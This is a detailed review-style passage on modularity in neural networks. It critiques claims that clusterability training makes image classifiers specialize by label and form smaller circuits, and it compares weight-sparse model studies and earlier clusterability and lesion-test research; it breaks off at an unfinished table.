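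Only one layer is divided, and it holds 1.5 percent of the CIFAR-10 network's weights. Every neuron in the first hidden layer still receives all sixteen filter maps, and every output neuron still receives input from all 64 neurons in the second hidden layer.

The division still has a large effect on how the network computes. If no weights connected the clusters, each block of sixteen neurons in the second hidden layer would depend on only one block in the first. The four clusters would then be four small networks that process the same filter maps separately and add their scores at the end. The real network, with a clusterability of 0.99, is close to this.

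The four small networks can share out the work in very different ways without changing the answer. Suppose the picture shows a truck, and consider only the scores for "truck" and "automobile":

| | Cluster 1: truck, automobile | Each of the other three: truck, automobile | Total: truck, automobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clusters do the same work | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 8, 4 |
| Cluster 1 handles trucks | 8, 1 | 0, 1 | 8, 4 |

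The totals are identical, so the usual penalty for wrong answers is identical too. The clusterability loss doesn't distinguish between the two rows either, because it depends only on the weights in one layer, not on the labels. Nothing in the training objective directly rewards giving trucks to one cluster. It could still happen as a side effect, perhaps because sixteen neurons can't learn to recognize all ten labels well and dividing the labels between clusters is more efficient.

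The ON and OFF tests can tell these two cases apart. In the first row, any cluster alone gives the right answer, and so do any three together. In the second row, cluster 1 alone gives the right answer, but the other three give "automobile", both individually and together.

### What the clusters did for each label

Golechha and colleagues ran both tests on a clustered CIFAR-10 network, with clusters numbered 0 to 3. In the February text they picked out these results:

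| Cluster | Finding |
|---|---|
| 0 | Learns a nearly complete circuit for "ship", and also helps with "airplane" and "bird" |
| 1 | Both sufficient and necessary for "truck" |
| 3 | Both sufficient and necessary for "deer" |

This looks a lot like the second row of the truck example. In February, the researchers concluded that clusters specialize in certain labels, and they suggested that later work might find themes that unite a cluster's labels. Ships, airplanes and birds, for example, all have a pointy front end.

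Blue backgrounds would also explain this grouping. Pasting ships onto green fields and frogs onto the sea would test that explanation. If cluster 0 detects blue, it should contribute to the "ship" score for the frog images but very little to that score for the ship images. If it detects pointy shapes, changing the backgrounds should affect its contributions much less. In either case, the cluster would be specialized for a feature that several labels share, not for ships specifically.

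For MNIST, they ran the same tests on the network without filters, and again described individual clusters as learning nearly complete circuits for various digits, without singling out any digit. Even a classifier with no hidden neurons does fairly well on MNIST, so sixteen hidden neurons could plausibly recognize all ten digits, and it is not surprising that one cluster is enough for some of them. If anything, it is more interesting that a cluster fails on any digit, since this suggests that the four clusters did not learn four copies of the same classifier.

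The charts show accuracies as bars without exact values. They also give accuracy only for each label, so they don't show whether a cluster that classifies ships correctly on its own also labels every other image a ship.

Golechha and colleagues also do not say whether they measured accuracy on training or test pictures. They report that the intact CIFAR-10 network is over 95 percent accurate on every label. A network with a single layer of sixteen filters would normally be far less accurate on photographs it had never seen, so they probably used training pictures. If so, the network partly memorized individual pictures, and the tests may partly measure which cluster memorized which ships. Running the same tests on the 1,000 test pictures per label would show whether memorization affects the results.

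### The ordinary network does it too

The July version added the comparison that the first two texts lacked. Golechha and colleagues took a network trained without the clusterability loss, cut it into clusters, and ran the same tests. This network also showed class specialization.

Golechha and colleagues changed their claim about circuits between versions of the abstract. In 2024, they wrote that their clusters "learn different, disjoint, and smaller circuits for CIFAR-10 labels", and the February 2025 abstract used the same three adjectives. In July, they wrote that their clustered models "do not exhibit more task specialization, but do form smaller circuits", and they dropped "aids Interpretability" from the title.

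Cluster 1 did matter more for trucks than for some other labels, but a network trained without the clusterability loss shows the same kind of pattern, so there is no reason to credit the training method. The loss did separate the neurons, and a researcher can study one cluster with very little interference from the others. However, there is no evidence that the cluster's role is easier to describe in terms of labels than the role of a group of neurons in an ordinary network.

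Arbitrary groups of neurons in an ordinary network can easily specialize by chance. Suppose that each of the ten labels depends on six neurons scattered at random among the 64 in the second hidden layer, and that the layer is divided into four blocks of sixteen. Each block would contain an average of 1.5 of a label's six neurons. But by chance, about six of the ten labels would have at least half of their neurons in a single block, and on average slightly more than one label would have at least four of its six there. Switching off that block would greatly reduce accuracy on that label. Someone looking through a chart of forty bars, one for each pair of label and block, would find a few striking examples and could report them accurately, even though the network had no organization.

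This is only a rough guide, because real neurons don't each serve a single label. But it suggests that three striking cases (ship, truck and deer) are about as many as one should expect without special training.

The negative result also calls for caution, because the ON test is much harsher on an ordinary network than on a clustered one. If it zeroes neurons in both hidden layers, each surviving neuron in the second layer loses 48 of its 64 inputs. Those inputs carried most of the signal in the ordinary network but hardly mattered in the clustered network, where their weights were close to zero. The ordinary network may therefore favour one or two labels only because it has broken down. The clustered network's specialization could in principle be genuine even if the ordinary network's is an artefact of the test.

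The July comparison also relies on judging bar charts by eye, which could easily miss a moderate increase in specialization, so it doesn't prove that there was none. Still, the February conclusion required a difference between the two kinds of network, and the July comparison did not show one.

One day after posting the July version, Golechha withdrew the workshop paper. Golechha and colleagues explained in the withdrawal notice that some of their interpretations "were incorrect" and that further experiments showed the techniques did not scale well. They didn't specify which interpretations, but the changes to the abstract strongly suggest they meant those about class specialization.

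In February 2026 the July version was still the latest, and Golechha and colleagues still listed it as under review. The code is probably public. The project began at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, whose profile *Satvik Golechha* says he worked there on neural network modularity in the summer of 2024. Golechha has a public repository that he describes as all his code for MATS that summer. The networks are small enough that an ordinary computer could handle the repeated training runs that would settle most of these questions.

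### Were the circuits ever disjoint?

The word "disjoint" disappeared from the claims about circuits in July without explanation, and the evidence that the circuits were disjoint had always been indirect. None of the three texts reports how much the circuits for different labels overlap. Golechha and colleagues could have calculated a Jaccard index for all 45 pairs of labels, because they had extracted a circuit for each label to measure its size.

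The paper's description of cluster 0 is evidence against complete separation. If the cluster is used for ships and also helps classify airplanes and birds, those three labels probably share some of its neurons. They could instead use different neurons within the cluster, but the ON and OFF tests can't detect this because they treat each cluster as a unit.

The labels can also share many weights, because the method separates weights in only one layer, not in the filters or the large layer after them. Even if "ship" and "truck" used different clusters, both could rely on the same filters for edges and colours. They very likely do, because there are only sixteen filters for all ten labels.

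The extracted CIFAR-10 circuits each contain at most about 1 percent of the network's weights, and circuits that small can look almost disjoint in any network. A low overlap figure would therefore need to be compared with the overlap between circuits in an ordinary network.

### The wrong level of granularity

The paper's explanation for the missing specialization is that the search for it may have been at the "wrong level of granularity". The clusters might divide the work in a way that doesn't follow the ten labels. For example, one cluster could handle colour and another texture, much like the two branches of AlexNet. A test that sorts pictures by label would then find only a weak and irregular pattern.

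This explanation is plausible, because people chose the labels and the clusterability loss contains no information about them. It is also hard to refute, because there are endless ways to sort pictures into groups, and with enough attempts one of them will match the clusters by accident. To test it fairly, a researcher would have to choose the groups in advance, for instance by background colour, and then show that the clusters in a clustered network follow them more closely than those in an ordinary network.

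Separating the clusters may also change the wiring much more than it changes what the network learns. Golechha and colleagues trained a tiny transformer to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours on a clock do at 12. It solved the task with its parts completely clustered, and its internal patterns closely resembled those that earlier researchers had found in an ordinary network. They take this as a sign that both networks learned the same algorithm.

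Results in language models were also mixed. Fine-tuning raised the clusterability of one layer type in Pythia-70m, a small language model, from 0.24 to 0.97 with four clusters. For GPT-2 Small, Golechha and colleagues charted how many of the four clusters fail on each test sample when left on alone, according to their later explanation. All four failed on about 30 percent of the samples in the ordinary version and only about 1 percent in the clustered version. The clustered version also had many samples on which only one cluster failed. The other three could each handle those samples alone, which suggests that they had learned much the same thing. In February, Golechha and colleagues had presented such results as specialization, on the grounds that most samples needed only one or two clusters.

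## Whether separated clusters give smaller circuits

Golechha and colleagues dropped the claim of extra specialization but kept the claim that clustered networks have smaller circuits. On both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the ordinary network's circuit was larger than the clustered network's for every label.

| Extra weights in the ordinary network's circuits | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest difference | 33.3% | 8.3% |
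| Largest difference | 90.0% | 67.7% |
| Average of ten labels | 61.25% | 37.5% |

These percentages are relative to the size of the clustered circuit. Relative to the ordinary circuit, clustering made the circuits about 37 percent smaller on average for CIFAR-10 and about 26 percent smaller for MNIST.

The clustered network had the smaller circuit in all twenty comparisons, but these come from only two pairs of networks. If clustering had no effect on circuit size, the clustered network would still have smaller circuits in both pairs one time in four. Golechha and colleagues mention no repeated training runs or error bars. They also say that the rule for when to stop pruning is based on loss and accuracy but give no threshold, and a different threshold could widen or reverse the gap.

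The individual percentages are probably less precise than they look. All ten CIFAR-10 figures match ratios of small whole numbers. For example, circuits of 7 and 13 units give 85.7 percent, and circuits of 10 and 19 units give 90.0 percent. This suggests that someone rounded the sizes to steps of roughly 0.05 percent of the network before calculating the percentages. If so, the true difference behind "85.7 percent" could be anywhere from 67 to 108 percent. Rounding errors mostly cancel out in the average, so they don't undermine the overall result.

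The average of 61.25 percent is also the same in the September 2024 paper and the July 2025 version, although the clusterability formula and the method of choosing clusters both changed between them. Most likely the measurement comes from the 2024 network and nobody repeated it on the later one.

### The deleted connections

An obvious objection to this result is that the circuits might be smaller only because training had already deleted part of the network. The clusterability loss pushes the weights between clusters towards zero, so a pruning program can remove them with almost no effect on performance.

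Golechha and colleagues reply that the network has only 1,024 connections between clusters. They argue that setting all of these to zero would remove only 0.37 percent of the 271,424 weights, so the circuits must have shrunk because the network reorganized them.

The count of 1,024 connections between clusters seems to be a mistake. With four equal clusters, 1,024 connections are inside the clusters and the other 3,072 run between them. Unequal clusters would change these numbers, but the number between clusters would fall to 1,024 only if one cluster held about 55 of the 64 neurons.

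A larger problem is that the reply compares the deleted weights with the whole network, although each CIFAR-10 circuit contains at most about 1 percent of the network.

| CIFAR-10 network | Weights | Share of network |
|---|---|---|
| Connections between clusters, as stated | 1,024 | 0.38% |
| Connections between four equal clusters | 3,072 | 1.13% |
| Largest circuit, at most | about 2,700 | 1% |
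| Average gap between ordinary and clustered circuits, at most | about 1,010 | 0.37% |

The last row follows from the published percentages. If ordinary circuits have at most about 2,700 weights and the clustered circuits are 37 percent smaller on average, the average difference is at most about 1,010 weights. The number of deleted connections could therefore be larger than an entire circuit and about three times the average difference. Even the stated figure of 1,024 would be enough to account for that difference.

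In the MNIST network, the 3,072 connections between four equal clusters also outnumber the weights in the largest circuit. The network has 54,912 weights, and the chart of its circuits goes up to 3.5 percent, or about 1,900 weights.

This arithmetic shows only that deletion could explain the result. Three quarters of the weights in the split layer run between clusters, so for deletion to account for a gap of 1,010 weights, an ordinary circuit would need about 1,350 weights in that layer. That is half of the circuit in a layer with only 1.5 percent of the network's weights. This could happen, because a weight in the split layer carries the whole output of a hidden neuron, while a weight in the big layer before it carries one of 4,096 map entries. Pruning may well keep a larger share of the weights in the split layer for that reason. A count of each circuit's weights by layer would settle this,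 but Golechha and colleagues don't give one.

Even if deleting weights alone explained the smaller circuits, they would still be a real difference between the two networks, because the clustered network has to work without weights that an ordinary circuit may need. But the difference might have nothing to do with clusters, since removing any 3,072 weights from the layer during training might shrink circuits just as much.

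The missing control is a network that loses the same number of weights without regard to clusters. It would be easy to train, because the clusterability formula only requires a list of which weights count as "inside". A researcher could replace that list with 1,024 randomly chosen weights, perhaps with 16 going into and 16 coming out of each neuron, and leave everything else the same. Training would then produce a layer with as few strong weights as before but no clusters. If its circuits were just as small, the sparsity of the weights would explain the small circuits. If they were clearly larger over several runs, that would be good evidence that separation itself helps.

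### Counting linear regions

Golechha and colleagues also offer two theoretical reasons to expect clustered networks to be simpler. The first concerns the number of linear regions. Each neuron in their network outputs zero for some inputs and a positive number for others. As long as no neuron switches between the two, the network's scores change linearly with the input. The switching points therefore divide the space of possible inputs into regions with a linear rule in each, and more regions allow a more complicated function.

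A layer of 64 neurons has at most 2⁶⁴ patterns of on and off, so two such layers together have at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁶⁴ = 2¹²⁸, which is an upper limit on the number of regions. Golechha and colleagues calculate a separate limit for each of four clusters in the second layer and add the four together. This would lower the limit to 4 × 2⁶⁴ × 2¹⁶ = 2⁸², a reduction by a factor of about 70 trillion.

But the clusters' pattern counts multiply, because all four clusters are active at once and any pattern in one can in principle occur with any pattern in another. Suppose, for example, that a layer has two inputs, x and y, and four neurons, each of which switches on or off along a line in the plane.

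- If every neuron takes in both inputs, the lines can point in any direction. Four lines in general position (no two parallel, and no three through the same point) divide the plane into 11 regions.
- If two neurons take in only x and the other two only y, there are two vertical and two horizontal lines. They form a noughts-and-crosses grid with 3 × 3 = 9 regions.
- Each pair of neurons has at most 2² = 4 patterns, so adding the limits for the two pairs would allow at most 4 + 4 = 8 regions.

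The grid has 9 regions, so the limit of 8 must be wrong. Splitting the layer reduced the number of regions only from 11 to 9.

For the real layer, multiplying the limits for the four clusters gives (2¹⁶)⁴ = 2⁶⁴, the same as the limit for the unsplit layer. These limits therefore give no reason to think that the split makes the function simpler. The actual number of regions may still fall somewhat, as in the example, because a split layer has fewer ways to place its boundaries. A trained network may also have far fewer regions than the limit, so only counting its regions would show how much simpler it is.

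### Counting directions

The other argument is about how many features a layer can represent. A feature can be a direction, meaning a combination of outputs across several neurons, rather than a single neuron. If two directions are orthogonal (at right angles), the network can read one without interference from the other. A layer of 64 neurons has room for only 64 mutually orthogonal directions, but if a little interference is acceptable, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

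Golechha and colleagues argue that splitting a layer into clusters greatly reduces its capacity. Leaving out constants, they estimate the capacity of a layer of n neurons as eⁿ, which is about 6 × 10²⁷ for 64 neurons. If those neurons are split into four clusters of 16, each cluster has a capacity of e¹⁶, and they add the four to get about 36 million.

This holds only if each feature has to lie entirely within one cluster. Suppose four neurons are split into two clusters of two, and two directions count as nearly orthogonal if they are at least 60 degrees apart. Three such directions fit within each cluster, like the three long diagonals of a hexagon, so six fit in total if no feature can span both clusters. If features can use neurons from both clusters, twelve fit, for example the sum and the difference of every pair of neurons.

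Training doesn't force features to stay within a cluster. Clusters 1 and 2 can each respond to water, and the output neuron for "ship" can use their combined response as a single feature. The clustered layer still has 64 neurons, so its output space still has 64 dimensions.

The argument relies on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees at least about exp(ε²n/8) nearly orthogonal directions in a layer of n neurons, where ε is the permitted distortion. For 64 neurons and an ε of 0.5, this is e², or about 7 directions, although 64 exactly orthogonal ones fit. The lemma gives only a lower bound on how many features a layer can hold, so it can't show that a split layer holds fewer than an ordinary one.

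Even correct versions of these arguments would not show that separated clusters give smaller circuits. Neither the number of regions nor the number of possible features determines how many weights a label needs, so the case for smaller circuits depends on measurement.

### Training with sparse weights

Splitting a layer into clusters is one way to set most of its weights to zero. Researchers working on language models have instead limited the number of nonzero weights directly and let training determine their positions. Their experiments are close to the missing control, but used very different networks.

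In the best-known example, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the model to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

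They tested these models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and similar units, called nodes, that could do the task to a fixed standard while every other node was held at its average value. At the same standard, the sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than those of an ordinary (dense) model that was about equally good at predicting code.

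Part of this reduction could come from how Gao and colleagues count connections. They count one wherever a nonzero weight links two nodes in the circuit. Suppose a circuit keeps 30 nodes in one layer and 30 in the next. In a dense model, there are 900 connections between them. If only one weight in 16 is nonzero, there are about 56, a 16-fold reduction with the same nodes.

Other evidence suggests that the sparse circuits are simpler. The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and Gao and colleagues could explain all of it. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records which type it is, and a later part of the model copies that information to the end of the text. A circuit for counting nested brackets works by averaging over everything that came before. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that very long lists would cause errors, and found this in both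 the full model and similarly capable dense models.

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on three tasks in ordinary English and counted nodes instead of connections. The sparse models had smaller circuits in the two tasks that involved choosing the right pronoun. In the third, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. So the advantage doesn't come only from counting connections, but it varies with the task.

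Drori also found the more basic problem that a small circuit may not be what the full model uses. One task was to complete sentences of the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged ___" with "him" or "her". In the sentences used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The full model also got 81 percent right when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have been matching the first name. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs on this model produced a circuit that got almost all of the same-gender sentences wrong.

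Pruning even found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. In most of Drori's tests, setting removed nodes to zero gave much smaller circuits than setting them to their average value.

These findings are a reason for caution about the CIFAR-10 circuits. Golechha and colleagues pruned by setting weights to zero, and they do not report checking whether each circuit makes the same mistakes as the full network or works on pictures not used in the pruning. A clustered network might simply contain more shortcuts that pruning can exploit. However, deleting weights step by step leaves less room for finding shortcuts than the search Drori tested, which adjusts all the choices about what to keep together.

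Another limitation is computing power. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is also still difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Neither limitation would matter much in a tiny image classifier.

### Smaller by which count

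Two other studies made existing language models sparser instead of training new ones. Draye, Lei and colleagues (*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, 2025) left the weights dense and restricted attention, the mechanism that passes information from one word to another. After further training, GPT-2 used only 0.22 percent of these links and predicted text almost as well as before. Its circuits needed up to four times fewer attention heads (the components that create the links) and up to 100 times fewer connections. These are best cases, but they show how much the measured reduction can depend on whether one counts heads or connections.

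Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced a table of weights with the product of two sparse tables, which hardly changed the model's behaviour. They treated the values that pass between the two tables as new units. Circuits made of these units had fewer connections than those found by rival methods at the same level of performance. A product of two dense tables did not give the same advantage, so the sparsity was important. This suggests that circuit size depends partly on how a researcher writes the weights, even when the model's behaviour stays the same.

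Comparisons within one method may be more reliable. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to predict steps in simple proofs, with three training runs at each of five sparsity levels. When they extracted the most compact type of circuit again, the models' ranking by circuit size stayed the same. The models in that ranking differed in their earlier training, not in sparsity, so the result only indirectly supports comparing clustered and ordinary networks. The study also shows that repeated runs are practical even for networks with over 400 million weights, about 1,500 times as many as the CIFAR-10 network.

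### Removing weights from an image classifier

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest to providing the missing control in an image classifier. Zhang took DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and removed the 70 or 90 percent of its weights that contributed least to the signals passing through the network, without considering clusters or labels. Brief retraining then recovered much of the lost accuracy. The original network classified 83.7 percent of pictures correctly, compared with 80.4 percent for the retrained network missing 70 percent of its weights and 61.5 percent for the one missing 90 percent.

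Removing weights made the network more modular. On Zhang's measure, which compares how well the network divides into groups with how well a randomly shuffled copy does, the score rose from 0.27 to 0.54 and then to 1.03. Zhang then extracted circuits for 100 labels. Counted in weights, the results look like a great success:

| | Original | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in a circuit | baseline | about 3 times fewer | about 9 times fewer |
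| Share of the remaining weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |

But removing 70 percent of all weights leaves 3.3 times fewer weights, and removing 90 percent leaves 10 times fewer. The circuits shrank slightly less than the network did, and they had slightly more nodes. The objection about deleted connections was correct in this case.

Zhang compared circuit sizes more carefully than Golechha and colleagues did. Zhang required the circuits of different networks to reproduce their own network's decisions equally well, and prevented the network from amplifying the remaining signals to make up for the missing ones, a problem Drori had found in language models. As a control, Zhang gave a copy of the network the same retraining without removing any weights. Retraining alone made circuits slightly larger, and removing weights made them larger still.

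The circuits were also reasonable to measure because a test showed that they matter to their labels. Removing 70 percent of the network's weights without retraining cut accuracy on American alligators from 92 to 48 percent. Restoring only the removed weights that belonged to the original network's alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92 percent. Across all 100 labels, restoring each label's circuit recovered 93 percent of the lost accuracy, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere recovered at most 42 percent.

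Zhang's method of correcting for the deleted weights would need a small change for the CIFAR-10 network. The split removes only about 1 percent of that network's weights, so dividing each circuit's size by the number of remaining weights would make almost no difference. The calculation has to cover the split layer alone, where the loss removes three quarters of the weights. If a circuit uses the same share of that layer's remaining weights as it did of the original weights, deletion alone explains the reduction there. Counting the neurons in each circuit would be a further check, since deleting connections doesn't automatically reduce the number of neurons.

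Zhang removed weights from a network already trained with all of them, whereas the clusterability loss and OpenAI's method both act during training. Zhang suggests that those two produced smaller circuits because a network can organize its work around a restriction that is present while it learns. The language-model results fit this explanation, but the retrained image classifiers had only two passes through the images in which to reorganize, and nobody has yet trained the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start. The CIFAR-10 network did show a reduction of about 37 percent, but there is no good evidence yet that the clusters caused it.

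## Clusters found in ordinarily trained classifiers

Training a network to form separate clusters did not make the clusters specialize more in labels. Clusters that form without such training might be different, because only the task would have shaped them. Golechha and colleagues found only faint clusters in their ordinarily trained network. But between 2017 and 2022, other researchers searched many more networks, including large classifiers, and some tested what the clusters do for each label.

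### Turning a network into a graph

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* represents a network as a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines of different strengths. In a fully connected network, each input pixel, neuron and output score is a point. A line's strength is the absolute value of the weight between its two points, so a weight of −3 counts as 3. In a convolutional network, each filter's output map (a channel) is a point, and a line's strength is the sum of the absolute values of the weights linking two channels. The convolutional graphs leave out the input and any fully connected layers.

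The normalized cut, or n-cut, measures how well a division into clusters separates the graph. For each cluster, it takes the total strength of the lines that leave the cluster and divides this by the total strength of all lines attached to the cluster's neurons. It then adds up these fractions:

n-cut = sum over clusters of (strength leaving the cluster ÷ strength attached to its neurons)

A line inside a cluster counts twice in the denominator, once for each end.

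For example, a layer might have four neurons on each side, split into two clusters that each contain two neurons from each side. Connections have a weight of 3 within a cluster and 1 between clusters. Each neuron has connections of weight 3, 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 8, so the total for a cluster of four neurons is 32. Eight connections of weight 1 leave each cluster, so the ratio of outgoing weight to total weight is 8/32, or 0.25. Adding the ratios for the two clusters gives an n-cut of 0.5.

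The n-cut divided by the number of clusters is the probability of ending up in another cluster after picking a cluster at random and following one of its lines, chosen in proportion to its strength. Here that probability is 0.5/2, or 25 percent. A lower n-cut therefore means better separation. With 12 equal clusters chosen at random and lines of equal strength, 11/12 of the strength of each cluster's lines would lead outside it, so the n-cut would be 11.

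Dividing by total strength discourages trivial answers, such as splitting off one weakly connected neuron, but doesn't rule them out. Some networks had an n-cut near zero because a few neurons had almost no connections to the rest, and the researchers retrained those networks.

### Spectral clustering

There is no known fast way to find the division with the lowest n-cut in a large graph. Spectral clustering, the method that Golechha and colleagues adapted for a single layer, solves an easier problem. Each neuron gets a number instead of a cluster, and neurons with strong connections should get similar numbers. The cost of a set of numbers u is:

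cost = sum over lines of strength × (difference between the two ends)² ÷ sum over neurons of total strength × u²

The method has four steps:

1. Write the strengths as a table A, and put each neuron's total strength on the diagonal of a second table D.
2. Calculate the normalized Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A).
3. Find its k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the table only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Here each list holds one number per neuron, and its eigenvalue equals its cost.
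4. Treat each neuron's k numbers as coordinates, and sort the neurons into k groups of nearby points.

In the example layer, the first eigenvector gives every neuron the same number, so the differences between neurons are all 0 and it doesn't separate the clusters. The second gives 1 to every neuron in one cluster and −1 to every neuron in the other. Eight lines of strength 1 connect neurons whose numbers differ by 2, so the squared differences add up to 8 × 4 = 32. Dividing by 64 gives 0.5, which is exactly the n-cut. In a real network the numbers don't separate as cleanly, and the last step can miss the best division.

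### Trained networks and shuffled copies

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* compares each trained network with 50 copies whose weights are randomly shuffled within each layer, because a search finds faint clusters even in random weights. The table shows results for five networks of each kind, all divided into 12 clusters. VGG is a convolutional design, here with 13 convolutional layers. Pruning gradually deletes the smallest weights until 90 percent are gone, and dropout sets randomly chosen neurons to zero at each training step.

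| Network | Dropout | N-cut after pruning | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Beat all 50 copies before pruning | Beat all 50 copies after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | No | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | No | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Yes | 10.27 | 10.07 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
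| VGG, CIFAR-10 | No | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 6.34 | 7.98 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The fully connected networks were reliably but only slightly more clustered than their shuffled copies. Even with pruning and dropout, about 70 percent of the connection strength of a typical cluster led outside it, compared with 77 percent in the shuffled copies.

For CIFAR-10, clusters beyond chance appeared only with pruning and dropout together. Of the 25 unpruned VGG networks, including those trained with other common penalties, only one was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), found a similar pattern in pruned, fully connected networks trained on grey CIFAR-10 pictures. Without dropout, only one of ten networks was more clusterable than all 320 of its shuffled copies, and five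 were less clusterable than every copy. With dropout, nine of ten were more clusterable than all their copies. The fully connected networks were poor classifiers, with a test accuracy of about 42 percent, but the VGG networks reached around 90 percent and showed the same dependence on dropout.

The largest networks gave more consistent results. Six publicly available classifiers trained on ImageNet were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies, but the difference was sometimes tiny. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, had an n-cut of 4.125, against an average of 4.185 for its shuffled copies. This means that about 34 percent of a typical cluster's connection strength led outside it, compared with 35 percent after shuffling. For VGG-16, the figures were 65 and 68 percent.

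### Why dropout produces clusters

Pruning lowers the n-cut partly because a graph with fewer lines is easier to cut. The shuffled copies of the MNIST networks also became more clusterable after pruning. But sparsity isn't the whole explanation for the fully connected networks, because shuffling only the surviving weights, with the deleted ones left in place, still made the networks less clusterable.

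In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) found that dropout made groups of neurons much more distinct but hardly changed their number. This is puzzling, because a neuron that can't rely on any particular input should spread its weights widely, which ought to blur the clusters, as they had also expected. They studied 249 MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the same shape as the MNIST network of Golechha and colleagues, and grouped neurons by how similarly they behaved rather than by their weights. With dropout, the neurons within each group became near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one could replace another that dropout had switched off.

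Lange and colleagues suggest that the same thing happens in the networks that *Clusterability in Neural Networks* examines. If so, some of the clusters are groups of spare units, which would show up clearly in the weights even if different clusters did not handle different labels.

### Clusters without meaningful labels

Networks can also form clusters without meaningful labels. In one experiment, networks were trained on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels. All ten networks trained without dropout memorized the labels. After pruning, each was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies, to about the same degree as networks trained on MNIST. With 60,000 random images, which were too many to memorize, no network was more clusterable than all its copies. Clusters therefore seem to come from learning, even when that learning is only memorization.

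Another experiment tested the link between clusters and labels more directly by mixing MNIST with pictures of vertical lines, labeled by the number of lines. In one version, labels 0 to 4 had only line pictures and labels 5 to 9 had only handwritten digits. The n-cut was 8.26, between the values for lines alone (7.36) and digits alone (8.88). It was lower, at 7.96, when every label included both kinds of picture. This is evidence against clusters for labels, because the two sets of labels in the first version need different features and should have been easy to separate into clusters. The evidence is only modest, since the line pictures are very artificial.

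Splitting the image produced stronger clustering than splitting the labels. The researchers trained networks on images of two digits side by side to give the last digit of their sum. Their average n-cut was 9.87, compared with 10.31 for shuffled copies of the same networks. When the two digits were always the same and the network only had to name them, the gap was much smaller, at 10.04 compared with 10.10.

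*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) examined what the first-layer clusters of such networks respond to. Almost all of the clusters responded more strongly to one side of the image than the other. This specialisation is by position rather than by label, since every label depends on both digits.

### The lesion test

Hod and colleagues also ran the most thorough test of whether naturally formed clusters favour particular labels. They clustered networks in four ways. The lines between neurons represented either weights or how closely the neurons' activity matched across pictures, and the clustering covered either the whole network at once or each layer separately. They used 16 clusters for the smaller networks and 32 for those trained on ImageNet. Because different layers do different things, they tested the part of each cluster in each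 layer separately:

1. Run the OFF test, and measure how far accuracy falls on the test pictures, both overall and for each label.
2. Subtract the smallest drop for any label from the largest. If accuracy falls by 30 points for trucks and by 2 points for frogs, and the other labels are in between, the range is 28.
3. Repeat this with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, and rank the real cluster among all 20 groups.

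To combine the ranks, they converted each one to a fraction p and averaged −ln p. A cluster with a larger range than all 19 random groups gets a p of 0.025, and one with a smaller range than all 19 gets 0.975. The average would be about 0.98 if the clusters were no different from random groups, and higher values mean that unusually many clusters rank near the top.

A second number, the effect, measures how the clusters compare with random groups on average. For each cluster, it is 2x/(x + μ), where x is the cluster's result and μ is the average result for its random groups. An effect of 1 means no difference, and an effect of 0.7 means the cluster's range is about half the average for its random groups.

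The first table shows overall accuracy drops, with the combined statistic followed by the effect.

| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Activity, whole network | Activity, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 / 1.12 | 2.05 / 1.06 | 1.46 / 0.88 | 1.69 / 0.93 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 / 0.84 | 1.10 / 0.81 | 1.73 / 1.08 | 1.46 / 0.94 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 / 0.68 | 1.15 / 0.81 | 1.40 / 0.93 | 1.56 / 0.96 |
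| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 / 1.21 | 2.15 / 1.17 | 1.89 / 1.13 | 1.66 / 1.06 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 / 0.93 | 1.29 / 0.97 | 1.30 / 0.98 | 1.31 / 0.98 |

In 19 of the 20 cases, significantly more clusters than expected were unusually important to the network. The exception was the small convolutional network with clusters based on weights in each layer. The next table shows the same two numbers for the range across labels.

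| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Activity, whole network | Activity, by layer |
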